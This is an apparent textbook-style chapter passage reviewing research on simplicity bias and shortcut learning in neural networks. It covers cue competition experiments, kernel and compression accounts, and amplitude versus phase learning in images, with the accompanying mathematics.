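Suppose every image contains two cues, A and B. To randomise A, the experimenter replaces it in each test image with the A from another image chosen at random, leaving B and the label unchanged. To swap A, the experimenter always takes the replacement from an image of the opposite class. If there are two equally common classes, a random replacement comes from the correct class half the time, so accuracy after randomising is the average of the original accuracy and the accuracy after swapping. If a network classifies perfectly using A alone, its accuracy drops to 50% when A is randomised and to 0% when A is swapped, while randomising or swapping B has no effect.

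A network may still use B even if swapping B leaves its accuracy unchanged. It might add up evidence from both cues but give A far more weight, so swapping B would make it less confident without changing any answers. A stricter test compares the network's raw outputs, called logits, before and after the swap.

### One simple cue against many complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, set up such competitions between cues of known complexity. They measure a cue's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that cue alone. In their linear cue, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 on some coordinate and the other between −1 and −0.1, so one piece separates them. In a slab cue, the classes alternate along the coordinate in separate intervals, or slabs, so five slabs need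 four pieces and seven need six.

One dataset has 50 coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly. One is a linear cue and the other 49 are five-slab cues. A random rotation then mixes the coordinates, so no single input number contains a cue by itself. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the linear cue alone. When Shah and colleagues randomised that cue, the networks' outputs ranked the two classes no better than chance. When they randomised all 49 slab cues, the ranking stayed perfect and the logits of a small network they examined barely changed. A wide network ignored the slab cues even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear cue reached 100% accuracy, so the slab cues were not too difficult to learn.

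Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. In the simplified data for the proof, the linear coordinate is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the slab coordinate is 0 for one class and either 1 or −1 for the other. The slab coordinate averages zero in both classes, so at the start of training the examples' updates to the slab weights nearly cancel, while their updates to the linear weights add up. After a short period of training, the linear weights are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the slab weights, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The network already classifies almost every new example correctly by then, which leaves little error to drive learning of the slabs.

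The preference can also reduce accuracy. In another dataset, the linear cue is ambiguous for 10% of examples and so predicts the label only 95% of the time, while each of the seven-slab cues predicts it perfectly. Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected networks, tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, but test accuracy was still between 94.0% and 94.9%. It barely changed when they randomised the slabs and fell to chance when they randomised the linear cue. Yet the networks fitted 98.4% to 99.9% of their training examples, more than the 95% possible with the linear cue alone. They must have memorised most of the ambiguous examples instead of learning a slab rule that would also have worked on new examples.

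These experiments concern function frequency. The label flips several times along a slab coordinate, as it does under the brightness rule when an image gets lighter, but only once along the linear coordinate, as under the column rule. The random rotation removes any connection to image frequency. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* still uses the same theory to explain why networks prefer a few low image frequencies in textures. Its networks relied on either a few low frequencies or many high ones, never on just a few high ones. But a weighted sum of hundreds of waves is still a linear rule, so needing many frequencies does not make a cue complex in Shah and colleagues' sense. The theory applies only if the high-frequency cue also needs a more complicated boundary, and counting frequencies cannot establish that.

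### Digits stacked on photographs

Shah and colleagues' image dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, places a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. Four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet, reached 100% accuracy using the digits alone. Randomising the photographs had no visible effect on the logits, even though GoogLeNet distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on that task alone. The networks were also vulnerable to a small fixed disturbance added to every image. For DenseNet-121, 99.3% of the most damaging disturbance's strength was in the digit.

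The digit half is simpler in several ways. Digits have high contrast, zeros and ones have very different average shapes, and images within each class vary less than photographs of cars. The experiment shows an extreme preference for the digits, but it cannot show that the number of linear pieces causes that preference.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, returned to this dataset with a four-layer fully connected network. As Shah and colleagues would predict, swapping the digits gave the first network nearly 100% error, and swapping the photographs changed nothing. Yunis then found the three input directions that each weight matrix of the trained network amplified most, known as the matrix's top singular vectors. Next, Yunis trained a second network from new weights, using a projection at every training step to prevent it from using those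 directions. Yunis then added the second network's own top three directions to the blocked list and repeated the process.

Over successive rounds, the networks came to rely on the photographs. In late rounds, swapping the photographs produced error rates above 60%. Error on ordinary validation images also rose, because the networks now used a harder cue.

Blocking directions in the first layer is equivalent to removing those patterns from the images, since the layer can no longer respond to them. The result therefore extends Shah and colleagues' finding that networks learn the slabs once the linear cue is gone, but Yunis did not have to know which cue to remove, because the directions came from the trained network. The re-analysis supports the original claim about what an ordinary network relies on, but suggests that this reliance is not a limit on what the network can learn.

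It also shows that the digit contains more than one cue. In the first round, the top two patterns in the first layer looked like templates for the two digits. In the middle rounds, the networks moved on to finer and finer detail in the digits, and only then to the photographs. Within the digits, coarse content came before fine. But fine digit detail came before even the coarse content of the photographs, so image frequency cannot be the only thing that determines which content a network prefers.

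A network might extract information about the photographs in its middle layers without using it in its answer. To check, Yunis trained a linear classifier on the middle layers of groups of five networks. The classifier distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for those from late rounds. The late result had a spread of 3.9 points, so this is only weak evidence that the later networks extract more.

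Networks trained with a different optimiser, Muon, still did not learn to use the photographs, perhaps because they could already solve the task with the digits alone.

### Setting predictivity and availability separately

In MNIST-CIFAR, changing how easy the digit is to extract also changes other things about it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built a dataset with separate settings for a cue's predictivity and its availability. Each example starts from two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the potential shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. For a label $y$ of +1 or −1, these are Gaussian with means $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6.

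The predictivity of cue $i$ is the probability that its sign matches the label:

$$\rho_i = P\bigl(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\bigr) = \tfrac12\left(1 + \operatorname{erf}\frac{\mu_i}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

A predictivity of 0.9 requires $\mu = 1.28$, and 0.85 requires $\mu = 1.04$. The network then receives a vector of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of unit length. The amplification $\alpha_i$ sets the availability. It multiplies the cue and its noise by the same factor, so it has no effect on predictivity.

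To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues test the trained model on a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$, including many in which the two conflict. With the model's answers $\hat y_j$ coded as 0 or 1,

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Bigl|\sum_j \hat y_j \operatorname{sign}(z_{s,j})\Bigr| - \Bigl|\sum_j \hat y_j \operatorname{sign}(z_{c,j})\Bigr|\right).$$

The reliance score is 1 for a model that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable because it contains information, so shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus that of the best possible classifier.

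When the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. It is right 90.7% of the time, barely more often than the core feature alone, and its reliance on the shortcut, measured on the grid, is about −0.67. Hermann and colleagues report a shortcut bias of 0.53 for one trained network. A model with that bias in this setting would have a reliance of −0.14, which means it would follow the core feature slightly more often than the shortcut. A model with a positive bias therefore uses the shortcut more than the best classifier does, but may still rely mainly on the core feature.

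The default model was a ReLU network with eight layers, trained on 3,200 examples. When the cues were equally predictive, it relied more on the more amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, the model relied more on it even though the core feature was more predictive. Hermann and colleagues then fixed the amplification ratio at 64 and the predictivities at 0.85 and 0.9, and varied the network. Deeper networks had a larger bias. In a separate comparison with a ratio of 32 and equal predictivities, networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than linear ones. A single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a bias.

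Another way to make a cue less available is to hide it behind random nonlinear layers, which the network has to undo before it can use the cue. When both cues were amplified equally, networks preferred the one behind fewer layers. This kind of availability is closer to Shah and colleagues' idea of complexity, while amplification changes only the cue's size.

### Availability as the amplitude of a wave

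Replacing the random directions $w_s$ and $w_c$ with two Fourier waves turns Hermann and colleagues' model into a competition between image frequencies. Each wave's amplification is then its typical amplitude. Under the power law for natural images, the ratio of 64 in the depth experiment corresponds to a wave with one cycle across the image competing with a wave with 64. A photograph 224 pixels wide can contain both waves, but a row of 32 pixels can hold at most 16 cycles, which limits the ratio to 16.

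Hermann and colleagues did not test waves, but on this reading their model predicts that a fully connected network will over-use coarse waves in photographs even when fine waves predict the label slightly better, and that whitening the photographs will remove this bias. It also predicts a stronger bias in a convolutional network, because pooling further amplifies coarse waves relative to fine ones. In the eight-pixel row from the single-cue experiments, pooling multiplies the amplitude ratio between a one-cycle and a three-cycle wave by 2.4.

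Their synthetic images are closer to ordinary pictures. Each 224 × 224 pixel image contains a circle and a square in random positions. The circle's colour encodes $z_s$ and the square's colour encodes $z_c$, and larger shapes are more available. ResNet-18 relied more on the circle when the circle was larger. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network was biased towards it even when its colour was less predictive than the square's.

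Enlarging a shape increases its strength and also lowers its frequencies. A uniformly coloured circle with four times the area has twice the overall amplitude, measured as the square root of its energy. It is also twice as wide, which moves its energy to frequencies half as high. The result could therefore reflect a preference for strong cues, low-frequency cues or both.

Hermann and colleagues varied frequency more directly, using pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They low-pass filtered only the background and trained ResNet-18 on the resulting images. The more fine detail the filter removed, the more the network relied on the bird. This suggests that the background was useful as a shortcut partly because of its fine detail, although blurring can also make land harder to tell from water and so make the background less predictive.

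Their theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which determines how quickly a very wide network learns each pattern. Hermann and colleagues calculate how sensitive a two-layer network's output is to a change in the amplification of each feature. In a linear network, they find no difference between the features. In a ReLU network, the difference has the same sign as

$$\alpha_s^2\mu_s^2 - \alpha_c^2\mu_c^2.$$

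The bias therefore depends on the product of amplification and class separation. At predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, an amplification ratio above 1.24 makes the network more sensitive to the shortcut. The formula gives only the direction of the bias. The first nonzero difference appears in the ninth derivative, which is a poor guide to its size, and the calculation also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.

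The linear result is weaker than it looks because its proof assumes that examples lie close to the centres of their classes, where the cues agree. The linear predictor in the same derivation weights each feature by the square of its amplification, so it would follow the amplified feature if the cues conflicted. The experiments are better evidence that trained linear networks have little bias. A linear model can learn high-variance waves first and still end up with little bias, because it can eventually compensate for a weak wave by giving it a larger weight.

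### Two directional cues in separate channels

In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) tested how an architecture's directional preferences affect a choice between cues. They used synthetic images with two grey channels of 32 by 32 pixels and put a different cue in each. Both channels are built like the single-wave datasets, with the label setting the sign of a fixed pattern. Either channel is enough for perfect classification. The cue has strength 1 in the first channel and 0.5 in the second.

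The patterns come from the network's preferred directions, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had calculated from untrained networks in earlier work. By choosing an early or late direction for each channel, the experimenter can make the architecture's bias favor one channel and the strength of the cue favor the other. After training, the experimenter sets one channel to zero and tests whether the network can still classify the images.

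When both patterns were early in the ranking, ResNet-18 used both and gave more weight to the stronger one, much like a classifier that keeps the two classes as far as possible from its boundary. For many other pairs, it used only the channel with the earlier pattern. LeNet also tended to rely more on the earlier pattern, even when the later one was stronger. A fully connected network always reached 100% accuracy, relied more on the stronger pattern and showed no dependence on the ranking.

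This is the most direct test so far of competition between directional cues, because the cues are equal in predictivity and form and the experimenter controls their strength. It shows that the architecture can outweigh a twofold difference in amplitude. It does not establish a general preference for low image frequencies, since many of ResNet-18's preferred directions combine separate frequencies. A version with one Fourier wave per channel, at equal strength, would show whether that preference exists. Setting a channel to zero also removes its noise, which makes the test images unlike the training images. Randomising the sign of one cue instead would avoid this.

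The same paper also shows that networks do not always choose the simplest boundary. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 photographs into two classes of five categories each and added a fourth channel with a linear cue. A fully connected network always used the linear cue. LeNet and ResNet-18 used it only when it lay along an early preferred direction. When the cue lay along a late one, they classified by the photographs instead, even though this takes a far more complicated rule and gave lower test accuracy.

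The number of linear pieces in a cue's decision boundary doesn't by itself predict which cue a network will use, because the architecture also matters. In MNIST-CIFAR, networks used the simpler cue, the digit, but digits are also strong patterns that convolutional networks extract easily. The linear channel had the simpler boundary, yet the network used the other cue when its architecture was badly suited to the channel's direction.

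### Shortcuts as leading patterns of a kernel

Networks favour some shortcuts because most training images contain them. In a typical bird dataset, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) represent such data as clusters, for example waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the images and has centre $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ in every direction.

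For a linear network, they show that the learning speed along a direction depends on how much of the data lies along it. If the centres are at right angles, the eigenvalue for the direction of cluster $k$ is

$$\lambda_k = V + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2, \qquad V = \sum_j \pi_j\sigma_j^2.$$

Large clusters and clusters far from the origin therefore produce patterns that the network learns quickly. After training with a squared-error loss, the weight along that direction has the size

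$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{V + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}.$$

Two clusters with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and centres at distance 1 show how differently the formulas can behave.

| Variance within clusters | Ratio of learning speeds | Ratio of final weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 5.2 |

When the clusters are tight, the network learns the common pattern much faster than the other one but ends up relying on both almost equally. When the clusters are broad, it learns the two at similar speeds but ends up relying mostly on the common one. Because variance within clusters makes the bias persist after training, Lim and colleagues object to theories that assume this variance is small, including the one by Hermann and colleagues.

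They also dispute that shortcuts come mainly from training methods that maximise the margin, the distance between the classes and the boundary. A penalty on large outputs counteracts margin maximisation, but in their linear model a very strong penalty leads to the same boundary as squared-error training, and that boundary still favours the common pattern.

For real networks, Lim and colleagues measure the availability of a labelling by how well it lines up with the kernel's leading patterns. On Patched-MNIST, where a small patch in the corner of a digit image acts as a shortcut, availability rose as the patch grew from 1 to 7 pixels across. In pretrained ResNet-18 models, the shortcut labels in two photograph datasets were more available than the true labels. However, they found these shortcut labels by inspecting the networks' predictions, so the photograph result confirms that the labels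 the networks tended to predict matched their kernels, but it is a weaker test of whether the kernel could have predicted the shortcut in advance.

For planted waves, the squared distance $\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$ is the wave's squared amplitude. This agrees with the learning law for linear models and with Hermann and colleagues' amplification. A further prediction is that showing a wave in more of the training images increases its eigenvalue, as strengthening the wave does.

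### Cue choice as data compression

In the compression account of Marty and colleagues, an ideal learner switches from a simple cue to a complex one when the number of training images reaches

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}},$$

where, as before, $L$ is the length of a rule and $D$ the number of bits it wastes per label. Suppose that the complex rule is always right. A simple cue that is right 75% of the time wastes 0.81 bits per label, and one that is right 90% of the time wastes 0.47. The more reliable simple cue therefore delays the switch by a factor of 1.7.

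Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits, where the task was to decide whether a digit is at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right answer and its colour was right 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was large. In another experiment, the shape was right only 85% of the time, and the last column of pixels contained one of 100 random watermark patterns that showed how to interpret the colour. A network that memorised the patterns could combine watermark and colour to get every label right. Networks relied on shape when the training set was of intermediate size and moved to the watermark with more data. If the watermark patterns changed after training, the extra training images would have made the model less reliable.

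To predict when the switch would occur, Marty and colleagues measured a length for each rule. They trained networks on growing numbers of images in which only one cue predicted the label, and added up the extra loss on unseen images before each network had converged. A rule that networks learn from few examples gets a short length. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976, although real networks switched gradually rather than all at once like the ideal learner.

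The correlation is impressive, and it shows that learning curves for separate cues can predict which cue wins when they compete. But those curves have to be measured on the same kind of network. The method does not explain why a cue is easy to learn, so it cannot be used to predict, before those measurements, whether a coarse wave or a fine one will have the shorter description for a network. The experiments also covered only small fully connected networks.

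More data may not help if training time is limited. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, built data from strings of bits in which the label depends on the parity of a hidden half of the bits. Longer strings make the cue less available, and random errors in the labels lower its predictivity. Placing several such strings side by side makes their cues compete. Fully connected networks improved steadily with more data. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, coped better with noisy cues but had difficulty with complex ones, even when these were highly predictive. With a fixed number of training steps, more distinct examples could slow the Transformers' learning so much that their final accuracy fell.

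The effect became weaker when Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data. More data then let the Transformers learn longer parities, as the compression account would suggest, but learning was still slower for parities they had only partly learned. The models differed in size, regularisation and learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. It still shows that the number of training steps can determine whether a network learns the rule that an ideal compressor would choose.

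### Where the accounts make different predictions

All these accounts predict that a network can rely on a simple, strong cue over a more predictive one, but they differ on what would reverse this. The table shows what each account alone would predict for a fully connected network trained for enough steps.

| Change | Linear pieces | Kernel | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the losing cue without changing its predictivity | No change | Shift towards that cue | Shift only if networks then need fewer examples to learn it |
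| Add more images from the same source | No change | Little change once the sample is large | Shift towards the more predictive cue |
| Give the losing cue a simpler boundary | Shift towards that cue | Shift if its kernel eigenvalue rises | Shift if its rule gets shorter |

The effect of a cue's strength can depend on the shape of its boundary. In Hermann and colleagues' formula, amplifying a cue multiplies the difference between its class averages, so it has no effect when that difference is zero. The slab cue in Shah and colleagues' theorem has an average coordinate of zero in both classes. The formula is therefore compatible with the theorem, which holds even when the slab cue has a much larger margin than the linear one. Similarly, strengthening an image wave whose sign gives the label should make a network more likely to rely on it early in training, but strengthening a wave with a random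 phase doesn't help a linear rule.

The dataset with a 95% linear cue allows a sharper test of the compression account. The cue leaves 10% of the labels completely undecided, so encoding the labels with it takes an average of 0.1 bits per label. Suppose that a network needs $n$ examples to learn the slabs alone, and that it needs about one bit per label until then. Learning the slab rule then takes roughly $n$ extra bits, and an ideal compressor should switch to it at about $10n$ examples. Shah and colleagues made sure that their training set was large enough to learn the slabs alone, but it may have been well short of the switching point. If networks still ignored the slabs at $100n$ examples, with training time increased to match, that would be strong evidence against the compression account. If they switched, extreme simplicity bias would look more like a result of limited data than a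 fixed property of the networks.

For image frequencies, the equivalent experiment would pair a coarse wave that predicts the label 90% of the time with a fine wave that always predicts it. The experimenter would vary the fine wave's amplitude and the number of images separately. In a convolutional network, the architecture's bias toward each wave's direction would also have to be similar, since ResNet-18 can fail to use a perfectly predictive cue because of its direction.

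## Experiments on amplitude and phase

A single wave can also hold two cues, amplitude and phase. Two classes differ in amplitude if one has stronger stripes, and in phase if their stripes are equally strong but in different positions. People rely heavily on phase, as the hybrids of a bird and a snake showed. Neural networks seem to use amplitude first, probably because they can often detect a difference in amplitude by comparing pixels two at a time, while a difference in phase can require comparing three or more at once.

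### What the amplitudes determine

The eight-pixel row from the earlier introduction to Fourier analysis (15, 9, 7, 9, repeated) contains a two-cycle wave and a weaker four-cycle wave. Shifting the phase of the four-cycle wave by 180° gives 13, 11, 5, 11, repeated. Both rows have a mean of 10. The average product of each pixel and its right-hand neighbour is 99 in both rows. For pixels two apart, the average product is 93 in both, and the rows also match at all remaining distances.

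The original and altered rows differ in the average cube of a pixel's deviation from the mean. This average is +24 in the original row and −24 in the altered one, because the original has narrow bright peaks and the altered row has narrow dark dips.

The same holds for any collection of images whose statistics do not depend on position. Suppose that the pixels average zero and that the covariance of pixels $m$ and $n$ depends only on their separation, $c_{m-n}$, with opposite edges of the image joined. The Fourier coefficients then satisfy

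$$E\bigl[X_k \overline{X_l}\bigr] = \begin{cases} N\sum_{\tau} c_\tau\, e^{-2\pi i k\tau/N} & \text{if } k = l,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels and the bar marks the complex conjugate. When $k = l$, the left side is the average squared amplitude, because multiplying a coefficient by its conjugate cancels the phase. The average squared amplitudes therefore determine all the pairwise covariances, and vice versa.

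Edges depend on phase, because a sharp edge needs waves of many frequencies to change from dark to light at the same place. Moving the edge changes every phase but doesn't change some combinations of phases, such as the phase at two cycles plus the phase at three cycles minus the phase at five. Detecting such a combination takes at least three Fourier coefficients, so these combinations affect only statistics that involve three or more pixels.

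The division is not exact, because amplitudes can also carry higher-order information. For example, images with a strong two-cycle wave might also tend to have a strong three-cycle wave. This correlation involves only amplitudes, but it is a fourth-order statistic.

### Low-order statistics first

If a network learns simple statistics first, removing the more complicated ones from its training images should make no difference early in training. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt tested this in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), using three imitations, or clones, of CIFAR-10. For the crudest clone, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class and drew new images from it. These images match the mean and covariance of their class but have no higher-order structure. Another clone came from ten image generators, one per class, and the most realistic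 came from a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step.

Refinetti and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-18 on the real photographs and on each clone, all from the same starting weights, and tested every copy on real photographs. The copy trained on Gaussian images was as accurate as the one trained on photographs for about 50 steps. The match lasted about 1,000 steps with images from the ten generators and about 2,000 with images from the diffusion model. They saw the same progression in other architectures, including a vision transformer. It also appeared in a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, so small random starting weights cannot be the whole explanation.

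They also analysed a single neuron that separates two rectangular clouds of points. Its weights first point along the difference between the class means, then adjust for the covariances, and finally move towards the best boundary under the influence of fourth-order statistics. Because the boundary is always a straight line, the neuron uses increasingly complex statistics without computing a more complex function, and a measure such as the number of linear pieces would not change.

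Equal accuracy is indirect evidence, since two networks can score the same for different reasons. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. In one test, they gave images from class $P$ the mean and covariance of class $Q$, using the map

$$T(x) = A(x - \mu_P) + \mu_Q, \qquad A = \Sigma_P^{-1/2}\bigl(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\Sigma_P^{-1/2},$$

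where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of each class. Of all the maps that achieve this, $T$ changes the pixels least on average. A network that used only means and covariances should assign the edited image to class $Q$, while one that used shapes should still choose $P$.

On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, assigned more than 40% of the edited images to class $Q$ after about 1,000 of its 65,536 training steps. Guessing would give 10%. The share later fell.

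Belrose and colleagues also tested the networks on random images that matched a class's low-order statistics but were otherwise as unstructured as possible. Accuracy on images that matched only each pixel's distribution peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on images that also matched the covariances between pixels. By the end of training, accuracy on these random images was often below chance. The networks had learned to use low-order statistics and then largely stopped relying on them.

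Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, found the same order in a task without labels. They trained a network to remove noise from grey-scale CIFAR-10 photographs. For about the first 1,000 steps, the network did equally well on real photographs and on Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance. After that, it did better on the real photographs. The order therefore does not depend on having classes to separate.

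None of these experiments separates amplitude from phase, because the statistics of CIFAR-10 images depend on position. If sky usually fills the top of the images in one class, the mean image of that class is brighter at the top. The position of the bright region is phase information, and a network can get it from the mean image alone.

### Swapping phases between cotton and lace

Textures avoid most of this problem because they look much the same everywhere. Ricci and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 30 hidden units to tell cotton from lace in grey patches of 16 by 16 pixels. During training, they tested it on ordinary patches and on hybrids made by swapping the phases of cotton and lace patches. Each hybrid kept the label of the patch that supplied its amplitudes.

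A network that uses only amplitudes does equally well on the ordinary patches and the hybrids, while one that uses only phases gets the hybrids wrong. After an initial period with little progress, the loss fell by a similar amount on both test sets. Later, the loss was higher on the hybrids than on the ordinary patches. The network had first used only the amplitudes and then started to use the phases as well.

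The early agreement is stronger evidence than the later gap. The gap might partly reflect how unusual the hybrids are, since the network never saw cotton amplitudes with lace phases in training. But if the network had been using phases from the start, swapping them should have hurt its performance from the start.

### Hiding the label in one phase

To work out how hard phase is to learn, Ricci and colleagues used the altered-phase construction described earlier to make two classes that differ only in phase. The inputs are rows of $N$ numbers. One class is Gaussian noise whose covariance does not depend on position. For the other, they replaced the phase $\varphi$ of a single wave with $\varphi + \varepsilon\sin\varphi + U$, where $U$ is a random number of quarter-turns.

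Without the random turn, simple statistics would reveal the label. At $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the class average would contain a faint wave, and the covariance would also change. Any wave is a sum of a cosine and a sine, and in ordinary noise each holds half of the wave's power on average. In the altered class, the cosine would hold 72% and the sine 28%.

A quarter-turn swaps the cosine and the sine, apart from a sign, so each again holds half when all four turns are equally common. Half-turns cancel the faint wave in the average. A statistic that multiplies $m$ copies of the coefficient contains the factor $e^{imU}$, which averages to zero for $m = 1$, 2 and 3. For $m = 4$ it always equals 1, because four quarter-turns make a full circle. The label therefore first appears in the fourth-order statistics.

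What remains is slight. Suppose that every wave has a variance of 1, and project the inputs onto a direction at angle $\theta$ between the cosine and the sine of the altered wave. The fourth moment (the average fourth power) of the result is about

$$3 + 0.38\cos 4\theta,$$

compared with exactly 3 for Gaussian noise. Along the cosine, the altered class has a fourth moment of 3.38, so extreme values are a little more common. In directions at right angles to both the cosine and the sine, the classes are identical.

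### Why learning takes about N cubed samples

Ricci and colleagues analyse a single neuron with output $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where the weight vector $w$ always has length 1. Every training step uses a new input, so the number of steps equals the number of samples. To solve the task, $w$ must align with the altered wave. Let $\alpha_u$ and $\alpha_v$ be the overlaps of $w$ with the cosine and the sine. With random starting weights, each overlap is about $1/\sqrt N$, or 1/16 for a 16 by 16 patch ($N = 256$).

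Averaged over the data, the loss near the start is

$$L(w) \approx 1 - c_1\bigl(\alpha_u^4 + \alpha_v^4\bigr) + c_2\,\alpha_u^2\alpha_v^2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. There are no terms of lower order because the classes have the same lower-order statistics. With overlaps of 1/16, the fourth powers are 1/65,536, so the loss is almost flat.

A rough calculation, equivalent to one that Ricci and colleagues sketch, shows how this leads to $N^3$. If $\alpha$ is one of the overlaps, the slope of the loss is proportional to $\alpha^3$, so a step of size $\delta$ increases the overlap by about $\delta\alpha^3$. The gradient from a single sample also contains noise in all $N$ directions. This noise lengthens $w$, and scaling $w$ back to length 1 reduces the overlap by about $\delta^2 N\alpha/2$. The best compromise is $\delta = \alpha^2/N$, which leaves a net gain of

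$$\frac{\alpha^5}{2N}$$

per step. Starting from $1/\sqrt N$, the overlap takes about $N^3/2$ steps to become large. The constant is not reliable, but the power of $N$ is. For a 16 by 16 patch, $N^3$ is about 17 million. For a 32 by 32 patch, it is about 1.1 billion.

If the classes differed in their covariances instead, the slope would be proportional to $\alpha$ itself. The same calculation then gives about $N\log N$ steps, or 1,400 for the smaller patch.

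Ricci and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large $N$, the neuron does not find the altered wave if the number of samples grows more slowly than $N^3$. With a suitable learning rate, it does find the wave if the number grows faster than $N^3\log^2 N$. In simulations with $N = 100$, the neuron failed when the number of samples was proportional to $N$ or $N^2$ and succeeded in the cubic regime. Bardone and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple denoising network, which needs a number of samples proportional to $N$ to learn pairwise structure and at least $N^3$ to learn fourth-order structure.

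These results show how hard it is to find a direction by small steps from a random start. The data contain plenty of information. A statistician who suspected this kind of cue could take 200 altered inputs, measure the phase $\psi$ at every frequency, and average $\cos 4\psi$ over the inputs for each frequency. The average would be about 0.38 for the altered wave and zero for the others, with a sampling error of about 0.05. The neuron is slow because it treats all directions alike and cannot process each wave separately.

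### Flattened and shared amplitudes

The theorem seems to conflict with the cotton and lace experiment, in which the network began to use phase soon after it began to learn. One difference is that every wave has the same variance in the theorem, while real textures have roughly power-law spectra. Ricci and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by training networks on three versions of the same images.

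| Training images | Do amplitudes predict the label? | Spectrum | Start of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Roughly power law | Early |
| Flattened: every amplitude set to 1 | No | Flat | Much later |
| Shared: both classes have the same amplitudes | No | Roughly power law | Earlier than with flattened amplitudes |

In the flattened and shared versions, only the phases distinguish the classes. Networks learned the shared version considerably faster than the flattened one, on patches 8, 16 and 32 pixels across. If amplitudes helped only by predicting the label, networks should have learned both versions equally slowly.

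The effect extended beyond textures and small networks. On ten broad ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and trucks, ResNet-18 started learning later with flattened amplitudes and learned faster when every image had the dataset's average amplitudes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, Ricci and colleagues gave all classes the first class's amplitudes and found the same pattern with stochastic gradient descent and Adam. They normalised the images in every version to the same overall magnitude, so the advantage of a power-law spectrum cannot come from higher total contrast.

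Noise may be part of the reason a network trained on flattened images learns slowly, though. Flattening a photograph strengthens its fine waves relative to its coarse ones, and the fine waves also contain sensor noise and compression damage, so more of the network's input is noise. The synthetic model avoids this problem because the experimenter controls its noise.

### How a strong wave reveals its phase

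When the waves have different variances, the same expansion of the loss gives

$$L(w) \approx 1 - \lambda^2\bigl(a\,\alpha_u^4 + b\,\alpha_u^2\alpha_v^2 + a\,\alpha_v^4\bigr)\left[c_4 + \frac{c_6}{2}\bigl(s^2 - 1\bigr)\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance of the altered wave, $s^2$ is the variance of $w\cdot x$, and $a$, $b$, $c_4$ and $c_6$ are constants. Ricci and colleagues prove this formula. The classes still have the same amplitudes, so $\lambda$ says nothing about the label, but it multiplies the effect of the phase.

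Suppose that $N$ is 256 and the altered wave has a variance of 16, while most others have a variance of 1. The neuron's starting overlap with the wave is still about 1/16, but the wave is four times as large, so it contributes four times as much to $w\cdot x$. The fourth-order signal grows by a factor of $4^4 = 256$, from 1/65,536 to 1/256. With equal variances, a pairwise difference would give a starting signal of the same size. In general, a variance of about $\sqrt N$ is enough to raise the fourth-order signal to that level.

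The other strong waves can also help, even if their phases are ordinary. They enter through the factor in square brackets, where a larger $s^2$ can amplify the signal from the altered wave. When this happens, the neuron first turns towards the strong waves as a group, then searches among them for the useful one.

Ricci and colleagues simulated this with $N = 300$ and six strong waves, one of them with an altered phase. The altered wave had a variance of about 17 and the strongest about 54, so picking the strongest wave would not have solved the task. The neuron partly aligned with the six waves as a group after about 100,000 steps. The loss began to fall only after about a million steps, as the neuron settled on the altered wave and lost its overlap with the other five. The theorem's scaling implies that even $N^3 = 27$ million samples would not be enough if the variances were equal.

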